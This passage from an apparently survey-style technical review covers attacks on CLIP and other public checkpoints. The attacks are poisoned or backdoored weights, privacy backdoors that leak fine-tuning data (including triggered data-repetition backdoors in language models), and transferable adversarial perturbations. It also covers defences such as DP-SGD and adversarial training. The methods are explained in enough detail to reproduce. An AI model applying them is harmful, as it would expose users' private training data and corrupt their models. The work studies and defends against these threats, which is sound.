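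In the two newest attacks that change the weights of CLIP or similar models, the user's training method seems to matter less than the data. Li and colleagues' attack worked with five training methods, though in the easier setting described above. In tests on house numbers, Poison-then-Hide had an ordinary ASR of 54.98% after LoRA and 54.10% after full fine-tuning. The LoRA figure comes from a single run with ResNet-18, so it is weak evidence about CLIP.

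FAB, an attack on language models, has a weakness similar to that of Poison-then-Hide. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), FAB succeeds significantly less often when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour.

The published results do not establish which attack is the greatest threat to CLIP users. Jin and colleagues compared their attack with FAB, Latent Backdoor, Hibernated Backdoor and an untargeted attack called NeuBA, but not with Li and colleagues' attack, which has the highest reported success rate on CLIP. The success rates in the two papers are also hard to compare because the users in Li and colleagues' tests trained on 16 images per class, while those in the RESISC experiments had about 19,000 images in all, or more than 400 per class. A backdoor is more likely to disappear with more training, so the difference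 between 99% in one paper and 60% in the other may be due more to the tests than to the attacks.

An attacker has to guess the user's task, which protects users of general-purpose checkpoints more than users of specialised ones. A person who downloads OpenAI's ViT-B/32 might want to classify almost anything. But an attacker who publishes a checkpoint for tissue images can be fairly sure that many users will train it to recognise tumours, and that "no tumour" will be one of the classes.

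## Experiments on checkpoints altered to leak fine-tuning data

The backdoors described so far change a model's predictions. An attacker can also alter a checkpoint so that the fine-tuned model reveals what the user trained it on, such as patients' scans or photographs of an unreleased product. Two teams introduced such attacks in 2024, in papers that share the title *Privacy Backdoors*. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues made it easier to find out whether a particular image was in the user's data, and tested their attack on CLIP. Feng and Tramèr made a model store whole training images in its weights, but did not test this on CLIP.

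### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital fine-tuned a model only on scans of cancer patients, anyone who finds out that a person's scan was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

Models usually fit their training examples better than similar new ones. For a classifier, the loss on an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 98% for a photograph in its training data and 80% for a similar photograph outside it. The losses are 0.02 and 0.22, so an attacker who guesses "trained on" whenever the loss is below 0.1 is right both times. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), fine-tuned models are more exposed to such attacks than pretrained ones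 because fine-tuning datasets are smaller and training often goes through them several times.

A single loss threshold works poorly because a model may have a low loss on an easy image even if it didn't train on that image. Wen and colleagues therefore used 16 comparison models, trained on different subsets of the data, to estimate the expected loss on each image with and without training on it.

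The experiments measured an attack's success by its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of training images the attacker identifies while mistaking 1% of other images for training images. Random guessing would score 1%.

### Raising the loss on chosen images

The attacker starts with a set of target images that they already possess and suspect the user may train on. Before releasing the checkpoint, they train it to do badly on those images. Write $T$ for the set of targets, $A$ for a set of ordinary images and $L$ for the loss. The attacker minimises

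$$\alpha\operatorname{mean}_{A}L-(1-\alpha)\operatorname{mean}_{T}L$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The second has a minus sign, so training raises the loss on the targets. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

If the user then trains on a target, the loss on that target falls sharply, while the loss on the other targets stays fairly high. In the invented example, the attacker might raise the loss on both photographs to 5. After fine-tuning, the loss might be 0.1 for the photograph in the user's data and 3 for the other one. The gap would be 2.9 instead of 0.2.

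Wen and colleagues tested this on CLIP ViT-B/32 with 1,000 targets. The user fine-tuned the model as a classifier on a random half of each dataset, and the attacker could see the fine-tuned model's confidence scores but not its weights. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Dataset | True-positive rate, genuine checkpoint | True-positive rate, altered checkpoint | Final accuracy, genuine | Final accuracy, altered |
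|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% | 96.16% | 95.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 84.37% | 83.43% |
| ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% | 74.95% | 74.79% |

On ImageNet, the attacker identified half of the targets in the user's data instead of a fifth. Final accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset, which few users would notice. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet before fine-tuning fell from 63.35% to 61.49%, and attacks that preserved more of this accuracy were weaker.

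A positive result is more reliable when the user trained on a larger share of the attacker's candidate images. In these tests, about half of the candidate images were in the user's data, so about 98% of positive results on ImageNet would be correct. If only one in 100 were in the data, 34% would be correct with the altered checkpoint, compared with 16% with an unaltered one. The attack is therefore better for confirming a strong suspicion about an image than for searching a large collection for images the user trained on.

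The attack cannot reveal an image the attacker doesn't already have. The attacker in these tests held a random tenth of the dataset as ordinary images, which is more than most outsiders would have. However, the leak may extend beyond the chosen targets. In a test on a language model, the true-positive rate was 87.4% for targeted personal records and 66.4% for other records from the same source, compared with 4.9% without the attack. Wen and colleagues did not report this comparison for CLIP.

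### How the leak varies with the training method

Wen and colleagues tested several fine-tuning methods, but used CLIP only for full fine-tuning and the linear probe. The other tests used GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, and personal records as targets. Each record appeared ten times in the training data, which makes it easier to memorise. For language models, the attacker lowers the loss on the target records instead of raising it. Fine-tuning then reinforces the target records that are in the user's data, while the model gradually forgets the others.

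| Model | Fine-tuning method | True-positive rate, genuine checkpoint | True-positive rate, altered checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full fine-tuning | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| CLIP | Linear probe | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-Neo | Full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo | LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo | LoRA, model stored at 8-bit precision | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-Neo | LoRA, model stored at 4-bit precision | 1.6% | 4.9% |

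With an unaltered CLIP checkpoint, a linear probe leaks almost nothing about its training data. The altered checkpoint removes most of that protection, even though the user never changes the encoder. A probe for the thousand ImageNet classes has about 513,000 parameters, which is probably enough to fit some of the images that the attacker has made unusually hard. The attack was easier to notice with a linear probe, because the probe's accuracy fell from 71.08% to 68.15%.

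The LoRA results suggest that training fewer weights reduces the leak but does not stop it, though LoRA on CLIP could behave differently. Showing outsiders only the language model's five highest probabilities also helped somewhat, lowering the true-positive rate from 87.4% to 44.8%.

### Weights that store one training image

Feng and Tramèr's attack can recover images that the attacker has never seen. It uses single units of a neural network as "data traps", each meant to capture one training example and keep it until the end of fine-tuning.

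A unit takes an input $x$ and computes $h=\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a single number called the bias. Suppose that an image $\hat x$ activates the unit, and let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w'=w-\eta g\,\hat x,\qquad b'=b-\eta g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w-w'}{b-b'}=\hat x$$

The attacker chose the original $w$ and $b$, so they can recover the image if someone gives them the new values. For example, if an image has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.9, and $\eta g=50$, the weights fall by 10 and 45 and the bias falls by 50. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives the pixel values, $10/50=0.2$ and $45/50=0.9$.

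Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so the trap has to close before other images overwrite the first. After the step above, the unit's value for a new image $x$, before the maximum with zero, is

$$(w\cdot x+b)-\eta g\,(\hat x\cdot x+1)$$

The last bracket is positive because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If $g$ is positive and large enough, the whole expression is negative for every later image. The unit then always outputs zero, receives no gradient and stops changing.

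To make $g$ large, the attacker connects the unit so that it strongly pushes the model towards an arbitrary class. The unit shuts off after capturing an image if that class is wrong for the image, which happens with probability $1-1/C$ for $C$ classes, or 90% for ten classes. Otherwise the unit stays active and later images blur the captured one.

Feng and Tramèr tested the traps on a small fully connected network, a ViT-B/32 vision transformer trained as an ordinary image classifier, and the language model BERT. Most images recovered from the small network were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Those from the vision transformer were grey and uneven in brightness but recognisable. CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder has a similar structure, so the attack could probably be adapted to it.

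The traps took up a large part of the transformer. After fine-tuning on Caltech101, its accuracy was 82.6%, while the original model reached 95.0%. The results cover only training runs that did not break down. A user who compared the checkpoint with a genuine one would probably reject it, though Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could hide the drop in accuracy by starting from a larger model.

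The attack also assumes full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. Many people use Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the division above would no longer return the image. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work.

To recover images from a transformer, the attacker needs the fine-tuned weights, which the user may, for example, have published on a model hub. For the small network, queries alone were enough, and recovering an image took fewer than 10,000. A simpler trap that responds only to one known image allows perfect membership inference from queries, because its weights change only if the user trains on that image.

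### What differentially private training guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Let $M$ be a training method with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in a single example. The method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P\left(M(D)\in S\right)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\left(M(D')\in S\right)+\delta$$

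A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance, such as 0.00001. If $S$ contains the models for which an attacker would conclude that an image was in the data, the definition becomes a limit on membership inference:

$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate can be at most 2.7% for $\varepsilon=1$ and 20% for $\varepsilon=3$. The 50.3% that Wen and colleagues measured on ImageNet would therefore be impossible with $\varepsilon=3$. These limits hold for any starting weights, including malicious ones, but they apply to single examples. If the user's data contain ten copies of a photograph, $\varepsilon$ is ten times larger for that photograph.

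The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in a random batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum. With $B$ for the expected batch size and $\sigma$ for the noise level, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_i g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right],\qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

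A data trap depends on one very large gradient, which clipping prevents. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gradient clipped to length $C$ and spread over them changes each weight by about $0.018C$. With $\sigma=1$, the noise on each weight is about 55 times larger and hides the image.

Clipping discards information and noise disturbs every weight, so both also make training less effective. Computing a gradient for each example takes extra time and memory. In Feng and Tramèr's tests on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on frozen features reached 36.4% accuracy with $\varepsilon=1$ and 42.0% with $\varepsilon=3$. They don't report its accuracy without differential privacy, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost.

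Clipping each gradient separately does not limit an image's total effect when CLIP is fine-tuned with the contrastive loss. Each pair's loss depends on the other pairs in the batch, so one image affects several gradients. Fine-tuning with ordinary class labels avoids this problem.

### How tight the guarantee is

Feng and Tramèr showed that a malicious checkpoint can deliberately create the worst case assumed in the proof behind DP-SGD, by directing almost all of one image's gradient to a few chosen weights. The proof assumes that the attacker sees every noisy step and that an example's gradient falls in the worst possible place. Many practitioners had thought this too pessimistic and accepted values of $\varepsilon$ above 8.

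Researchers calculated how much an attacker could learn from queries to the final model. When the proven $\varepsilon$ was between 1 and 8, the leak corresponded to an $\varepsilon$ 64% to 73% as large. The true guarantee is therefore not much better than the proven one when the publisher is untrustworthy. These tests used a small image model with most layers frozen.

Even when $\varepsilon$ is large, most members can be hard to identify. Suppose each step includes the target image with probability $q$. After $n$ steps, the image has moved the chosen weights by about $qnC$, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C\sqrt n$, so the signal is about $q\sqrt n/\sigma$ standard deviations. With the settings Feng and Tramèr used for $\varepsilon=8$ ($q=0.01$, $\sigma=1$ and about 15,600 steps), this is 1.25, which gives a true-positive rate of about 14% at a 1% false-positive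 rate. For $\varepsilon=3$, the true-positive rate is about 4%. The leak comes close to the proven limit only at much stricter thresholds, where the attacker identifies very few images but is almost never wrong.

Two other papers support the conclusion that leaks can come close to the proven limit. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) also chose worst-case starting weights and measured leaks close to the limit by querying shallow models. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructed a loss function for which the limit is exact even if the attacker sees only the final model. It remains uncertain how close to the limit an attacker could get with a realistic loss and randomly sampled batches.

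### Later attacks

Most later work concerns language models. In *PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), altered checkpoints raised the true-positive rate of membership inference from 0.52% to 68.33% on medical abstracts, but only from 0.30% to 2.40% on company emails, both at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Differentially private training reduced the risk, though a few secrets still leaked.

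Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that an attacker does not need to know the data in advance or see the final weights. They trained language models to repeat their fine-tuning data in response to a secret instruction, and recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 user queries word for word. Differential privacy stopped the attack only when it also substantially reduced performance. A CLIP classifier outputs scores rather than text, so it could not leak images in this way.

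In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) recovered training images from vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA. Their attacker runs a server for federated learning, in which users train on their own devices and send the server their gradients. Someone who downloads a checkpoint and trains it alone sends no gradients, so this attack does not apply to them. But an attacker can also supply malicious code along with the weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* and recovered over 98% of the passwords and similar secrets they targeted in a language model's training data.

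Membership inference against genuine checkpoints has also improved. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, concluded that earlier work had substantially underestimated how much ordinary fine-tuned language models leak. The low rates that Wen and colleagues reported for genuine language models may therefore be out of date, and tampering may add less to the leak than they reported. Their rate for genuine models on a set of medical notes had already risen from 2.4% in the preprint to 56.0% in the published version, while the rate with tampering stayed above 90%.

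The CLIP figures are the same in both versions. None of these later papers repeats the CLIP experiments, which are still the only ones that directly measure how much an altered CLIP checkpoint leaks. The experiments cover full fine-tuning and linear probes but not LoRA or prompt learning.

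## Experiments that attack fine-tuned models through the public checkpoint

These experiments use genuine checkpoints. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the public weights and tries them on a private model fine-tuned from those weights, so the attack's success depends on how much of the public model remains after fine-tuning.

### Moving an embedding with small pixel changes

The attacker usually doesn't know which labels the private model uses, so they cannot aim for a particular wrong one. Instead, they look for a small change $\delta$ that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from its clean value:

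$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\left(f_V(x+\delta),f_V(x)\right)\qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Here $f_V$ is the public image encoder. A common limit is $\varepsilon=8/255$, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files. A change this small is hard to see. To make a universal perturbation, the attacker finds a single $\delta$ that minimises the average similarity when added to many images.

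The attack transfers easily if the user has trained only a linear probe, because the probe receives exactly the embedding that the attacker distorted. If the user has fine-tuned the encoder, the attack's success depends on how much the weights have changed from the public checkpoint.

A calculation for one unit in the first layer shows why small weight changes during fine-tuning may not protect the user. If the unit's weight on pixel value $i$ is $w_i$, the attacker gets the largest effect by raising pixel values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, each by $\varepsilon$. This adds $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$ to the unit's input. In ViT-B/32, which cuts images into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, such a unit has 3,072 inputs. If its weights were all about the same size, random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ would typically have an effect about 55 times smaller.

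Now suppose fine-tuning changes each weight to $w_i+e_i$. The same $\delta$ adds

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\operatorname{sign}(w_i)(w_i+e_i)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\left(\sum_i|w_i|-\sum_i|e_i|\right)$$

If the changes add up to 10% of the original weights, at least 90% of the effect survives. Usually more survives, because changes unrelated to the signs of the weights mostly cancel out. The calculation covers only one layer, and the layers above may have learned to treat its output differently.

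### Perturbations aimed at the first layer

Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), measured how far each layer's weights moved when three public encoders were fine-tuned. The later layers moved more than the early ones. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which almost every image task needs, so they require little change during fine-tuning.

Their attack, L4A, therefore targets the first layer instead of the final embedding. It searches for a universal perturbation that makes that layer's output as large as possible, which drowns out the features that later layers rely on. The attacker computes the perturbation from ImageNet photographs, but a user's images may be darker or have less contrast. To account for this, the best version of L4A also uses random noise images with varying brightness and contrast.

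Ban and Dong tested L4A on models fine-tuned for ten tasks, changing each pixel by at most 0.05, or about 13/255. The main results are for encoders pretrained with SimCLR and MAE, two methods that use images without captions. The figures are error rates on attacked images, averaged over the ten tasks, so they include mistakes the models would have made without the attack.

| Public encoder | Best earlier attack | L4A with noise images |
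|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| ResNet-101 (SimCLR) | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 77.69% | 95.30% |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. With ResNet-101, the error rate was 94.99% on Oxford Pets but only 11.40% on house numbers, which may be little higher than the model's error rate without an attack.

An attack's strength on the public model did not reliably predict its strength after fine-tuning. An older universal perturbation, UAP, fooled the ResNet-101 model on 88% of ImageNet images but caused an average error rate of only 44% on the ten tasks. The basic version of L4A fooled the model on only 37% of ImageNet images but caused an average error rate of 67% on the tasks. Ban and Dong explain this by comparing the gradients that an attack computes on different images. The average cosine similarity between two such gradients was 0.61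 for L4A and 0.002 for UAP. When gradients from different images point in similar directions, a perturbation computed from those images should also work on images the attacker has never seen.

In one test, longer fine-tuning made the model more vulnerable to the attack. After five passes through STL10, a dataset of everyday objects, the model had 95.38% accuracy on clean images and 55.02% on attacked ones. After 19 passes, clean accuracy was 1.63 points higher, but accuracy on attacked images had dropped to 28.96%. A user who trains until clean accuracy stops improving could therefore end up with a more vulnerable model than one who stops earlier.

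### AdvEncoder and AdvCLIP

L4A works best when the attacker has images like those used in pretraining. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows neither the pretraining data nor the user's data. Its attack, AdvEncoder, trains a small generator network to produce either a faint universal perturbation or a visible patch covering 3% of the image. The training objective pushes the embeddings of attacked images away from those of the clean images. It also rewards changes to fine detail and texture, because image classifiers depend heavily on texture.

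They attacked encoders from 14 pretraining methods, all with the small ResNet-18 architecture, on four classification datasets. They computed the attacks with two different sets of images, which made eight settings for each encoder. Averaged over these settings, the success rate ranged from 61% to 88% for the perturbation and from 78% to 95% for the patch, depending on the encoder and its pretraining data.

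Most of these tests left the encoder frozen. Zhou and colleagues also took encoders pretrained with MoCo v2+ and fine-tuned all their weights on each of the four datasets. They report that the attack remained highly effective, but show the results only as graphs. The test suggests that full fine-tuning is not a dependable defence, though it covers only one pretraining method and a small architecture.

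Some of the same researchers then attacked CLIP itself in *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They trained a generator to make a universal patch that moves an image's embedding away from both its clean value and its caption's embedding. A second part of the objective separates images that were close together in the embedding space. Without it, the embedding of an attacked dog picture might move some distance and still match texts about dogs.

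One study assumed that users train only a linear layer on CLIP's embeddings, on the grounds that fine-tuning CLIP itself "would negate the benefits of choosing it in the first place". Many people do fine-tune CLIP, so the results apply to only some users. A patch computed from one set of web photographs lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers built on five OpenAI encoders by an average of 63 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 70 on traffic signs.

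The patch's effect depended heavily on the images used to compute it. With ViT-B/16, a patch computed from one image collection cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 83 points, while a patch from another collection cut it by 41. The attacker cannot check which patch works better without access to the user's model or a good imitation of it.

### More than 20 systems built on CLIP

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on more than 20 published models built from CLIP for four tasks harder than classification: outlining objects, detecting them, writing captions and answering questions about images. The attacker had only one of two CLIP image encoders and could not query the targets.

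Their method, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), computes a separate perturbation for each picture. A system that outlines objects needs information about every part of the picture, so distorting one overall embedding may not be enough. PRM instead distorts the representation of every small region at every layer. With $f_l^p$ for the values that layer $l$ computes for region $p$, the attacker minimises

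$$\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\cos\left(f_l^p(x+\delta),f_l^p(x)\right)$$

The table gives results for some of the targets at a limit of 8/255. For segmentation, which means outlining objects, the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. In every row, a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Target and task | No attack | Attack computed on ViT-B/16 | Attack computed on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
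| SAN with ViT-B/16, segmentation | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| FC-CLIP with ConvNeXt-L, segmentation | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| Detic, detection of familiar classes | 51.10 | 20.12 | 15.37 |
| LLaVA, captions (CIDEr) | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, questions (accuracy) | 54.1% | 37.6% | 50.2% |

The attack was usually strongest when the attacker's encoder had the same architecture as the target's, but it could also work when the architectures differed. An attack computed on ViT-B/16 cut LLaVA's caption score almost in half, even though LLaVA uses the larger ViT-L/14.

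The strongest attack reduced detection models to 29% of their normal performance on familiar classes and 14% on classes they had not seen in their own training. The larger drop on new classes is consistent with the attack working through what CLIP learned in pretraining, which is all a detector can rely on for those classes. Question answering was the hardest task to disrupt, with accuracy at about 67% of its normal level. Hu and colleagues suggest that these systems often guess answers from the wording of the question, which would make a distorted image matter less.

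PRM worked better when it distorted all the layers than when it distorted only one. This seems to contradict Ban and Dong's advice to attack the first layer, but the two attacks had different targets. Ban and Dong attacked encoders that users had fine-tuned, while many systems built on CLIP use the encoder's deeper features almost unchanged. The PRM results do not separate frozen encoders from retrained ones, so they give little idea of how much protection retraining offers.

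### A fine-tuned detector that mostly resisted

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, report a counterexample involving DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from OpenAI's ResNet-50 model. A standard attack computed on the public model cut that model's share of correct first results in matching images with captions from 46.24% to 0.1%. The same attacked images reduced DenseCLIP's detection score only from 24.0 to 20.3, or about 15%. The strongest earlier attack on image–text models that they tried reduced it to 18.8.

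The pixel limit was the same as in the PRM experiments, so the difference must come from the attack or the target. The standard attack disrupts the public model's final output. Fine-tuning for detection changes how the model uses its features, so a perturbation just large enough to spoil the public model's output may not spoil the detector's. PRM distorts features throughout the network, but Hu and colleagues did not test it on DenseCLIP, so it is unclear whether it would have done better.

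Liu and colleagues' own attack reduced the detection score to 5.1, but it required the private detector's weights as well as the public ones, so an outsider with only the checkpoint could not carry it out. Their result shows that an attack built from a public checkpoint may not work on a model fine-tuned from it, even when the attacker knows which checkpoint the victim used.

### What helps the attacker most

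An attacker may know more than the name of the checkpoint. A company might mention its dataset in a blog post or describe its training method in a model card. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They call this setting, where the attacker has partial knowledge, grey-box, between white-box and black-box.

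The researchers fine-tuned each of 21 public encoders with four methods on each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers). The methods differed in whether they trained all the weights or only the newly added layers, and in whether they added one new layer or three. This makes 336 models. The researchers report 352, and the other 16 probably come from a second set trained for a separate test.

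Each model then served as the victim, with the other models fine-tuned from the same encoder as proxies. The researchers computed adversarial examples on a proxy and tried them on the victim. A proxy trained on the victim's dataset but with a different method represents an attacker who knows the dataset but not the method. There were about 20,000 such comparisons.

The proxies revealed a clear order of importance:

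1. **Training method.** Attacks lost most strength when the attacker was wrong about whether the user had trained the whole model or only the new layers.
2. **Dataset.** Not knowing the user's dataset was the second most damaging gap.
3. **Number of new layers.** This hardly mattered.

The strength of proxy attacks also depended heavily on how the user fine-tuned the model. They were nearly as strong as a white-box attack when the user trained only the new layers, but much weaker when the user trained all the weights. In the latter case, extra knowledge about the training barely helped the attacker. Proxy attacks were also weaker on pets and flowers than on the two general datasets.

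Arakelyan and colleagues then tested a "backbone attack", which requires no proxy training. It uses only the public encoder and the objective given above, moving each image's embedding away from its clean value. It beat almost all the proxy attacks and approached white-box strength, whichever method and dataset the user had chosen. This is probably because a proxy attack targets the mistakes of one classifier, and the victim's classifier may have different decision boundaries. Distorting the embedding does not depend on where those boundaries are.

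In the separate test, all the victim models started from one ResNet-50 encoder, and each had a twin trained with the same data, method and new layers but a different batch size. Attacks through the twin were on average no stronger than the backbone attack, and sometimes weaker. Because the twins also started from the public encoder, the test shows that knowing the user's training recipe adds little once the attacker has the checkpoint. The paper instead presents it as a comparison between knowing the encoder's weights and knowing everything else. A company that names its checkpoint therefore gains little protection from keeping its recipe secret.

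The comparison with query-based attacks is less convincing. Arakelyan and colleagues describe the backbone attack as better than a strong black-box attack with a sizeable budget. The black-box attack searches for a harmful change by observing the victim model's answers, and they allowed it 10 queries per image. According to their own survey of the field, such attacks need between 1,000 and 100,000. An attacker with unlimited queries might do much better. The result still matters for services that limit or monitor queries, because these limits would hinder the query-based attack but not one computed entirely on the attacker's own machine.

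The success measure is the error rate on attacked images, which again includes mistakes the model would make without an attack. For adversarial examples created on one model and tested on another, the average error rate ranged from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10, depending on the encoder, and from 25% to 50% on Oxford Flowers.

All 21 encoders had learned from images alone, and none was a CLIP model. Some came from older methods, such as predicting the colours of a black-and-white photograph. The nearest evidence for CLIP is mixed, because PRM succeeded but DenseCLIP was resistant.

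### One perturbation for many encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested an attacker who does not know which CLIP model the victim uses, as when a developer withholds the checkpoint's name. The attack computes one universal perturbation on a large collection of public CLIP encoders, in the hope that a perturbation that fools all of them will also fool others. The collection excluded every encoder the victims used.

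Computing gradients for dozens of encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses only a few at a time. It prefers the encoders that the current perturbation fools least, while making sure that it tries all of them. Each encoder $i$ has the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between clean and attacked embeddings, which is high if the encoder still resists the attack. $n_i$ is the number of times the attacker has used this encoder, and $n$ is the total for all encoders. At each step the attacker uses the encoders with the highest scores. In an invented example with $n=100$, an encoder with a similarity of 0.8 that has been used 40 times scores 1.28, and one with a similarity of 0.3 that has been used 4 times scores 1.82. The attacker chooses the second because its low average is based on so few trials.

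Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation, limited to 12/255, in zero-shot classification on eight datasets and nine CLIP encoders. They define success as the share of normal accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75% success.

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| AdvCLIP, better of two patches | 3.1% |
| Best earlier universal perturbation | 51.6% |
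| X-Transfer's objective with one encoder | 48.4% |
| X-Transfer with 16 encoders | 69.2% |
| X-Transfer with 32 encoders | 73.6% |
| X-Transfer with 64 encoders | 75.6% |

AdvCLIP's poor result is not surprising, since it was designed for an attacker who knows the victim's checkpoint, but it shows how much that knowledge can help a simpler attack.

The gain came mainly from the number of encoders. Going from one to 16 added about 21 points, and going from 16 to 64 added about 6 more. The selection rule contributed less, since choosing at random from 16 encoders gave 66.9%, only 2.3 points below the full method. Using a few encoders at a time mostly saves computing time. Using all 16 at every step took 8 days on one graphics processor, while using one at a time took 0.3 days and worked almost as well.

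The same perturbation also degraded large vision-language models, although the attacker computed it without using any of them. The figures are the share of the normal score that the attack removed when the collection contained 64 encoders.

| System | Captions (COCO), best earlier attack | Captions (COCO), X-Transfer | Questions (OK-VQA), best earlier attack | Questions (OK-VQA), X-Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
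| OpenFlamingo-3B | 22.9% | 53.3% | 13.4% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 17.2% | 29.6% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 13.0% | 64.1% | 17.2% | 53.7% |

A single universal perturbation left LLaVA with about 70% of its caption score, which is far from disabling it. PRM removed nearly half of the score at a smaller pixel limit, but it needs a new perturbation for every picture. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation once and publish it for anybody to use. Huang and colleagues have released a collection of theirs for testing defences.

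They also made targeted versions, which push images towards a text the attacker chooses. In zero-shot classification, with that text added to the list of classes, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average over ten texts. For similarity to the chosen text, on a scale where identical sentences score 100, LLaVA's captions scored 14.2 and OpenFlamingo's 17.8. These scores are low given the paper's claim that the answers of large vision-language models closely match the text. Some captions clearly shifted towards it, but the models rarely repeated it.

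Many of the untargeted perturbations contain building-like shapes and meaningless text. Their appearance depends on the encoders' training data; for example, perturbations computed on CLIP models trained with satellite images look like satellite images. This supports the view that the attack exploits features that CLIP models share because their training data and objectives are similar. Such perturbations can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, unlike a planted trigger, which works only on models that someone has altered.

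We can learn little about fine-tuned encoders from these experiments, because they used the nine CLIP encoders exactly as released and LLaVA-1.5 keeps its encoder frozen. A user who has fine-tuned the encoder on their own images might be better protected, particularly because the attacker does not know which checkpoint the user started from.

### Encoders trained to resist

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The general objective has two nested parts:

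$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)$$

The inner part finds the most damaging change within the pixel limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage. Doing this throughout CLIP's pretraining would take an enormous amount of compute, so researchers do it in a short fine-tuning stage and hope that the resistance extends to other datasets.

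TeCoA, an early method of this kind, keeps the text encoder frozen and trains the image encoder so that attacked images still match the text for their correct class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, found that TeCoA made CLIP more resistant to attacks on datasets it had not trained on, but substantially reduced its accuracy on ordinary images. The training used TinyImageNet, a small set of photographs, and the model lost some of the general knowledge that makes CLIP useful.

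FARE, a later method, needs no labels. It trains the encoder $f$ so that the embedding of an attacked image stays close to the one that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the clean image:

$$\min_{f}\ \operatorname{mean}_x\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

This is nearly the reverse of the attacker's objective. Because the embeddings of clean inputs also stay near their original values, the new encoder can replace the old one in a system such as LLaVA without retraining the language model.

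Wang and colleagues tried to limit TeCoA's side effects with PMG-AFT, a method that adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. One keeps the model's output on attacked images close to the original CLIP's output on the same images, and the other keeps that output close to the model's own output on clean images. Averaged over the test datasets, PMG-AFT beat the best earlier method by 4.99 percentage points in accuracy under attack and by 8.72 points in accuracy on clean images, which the earlier training had reduced.

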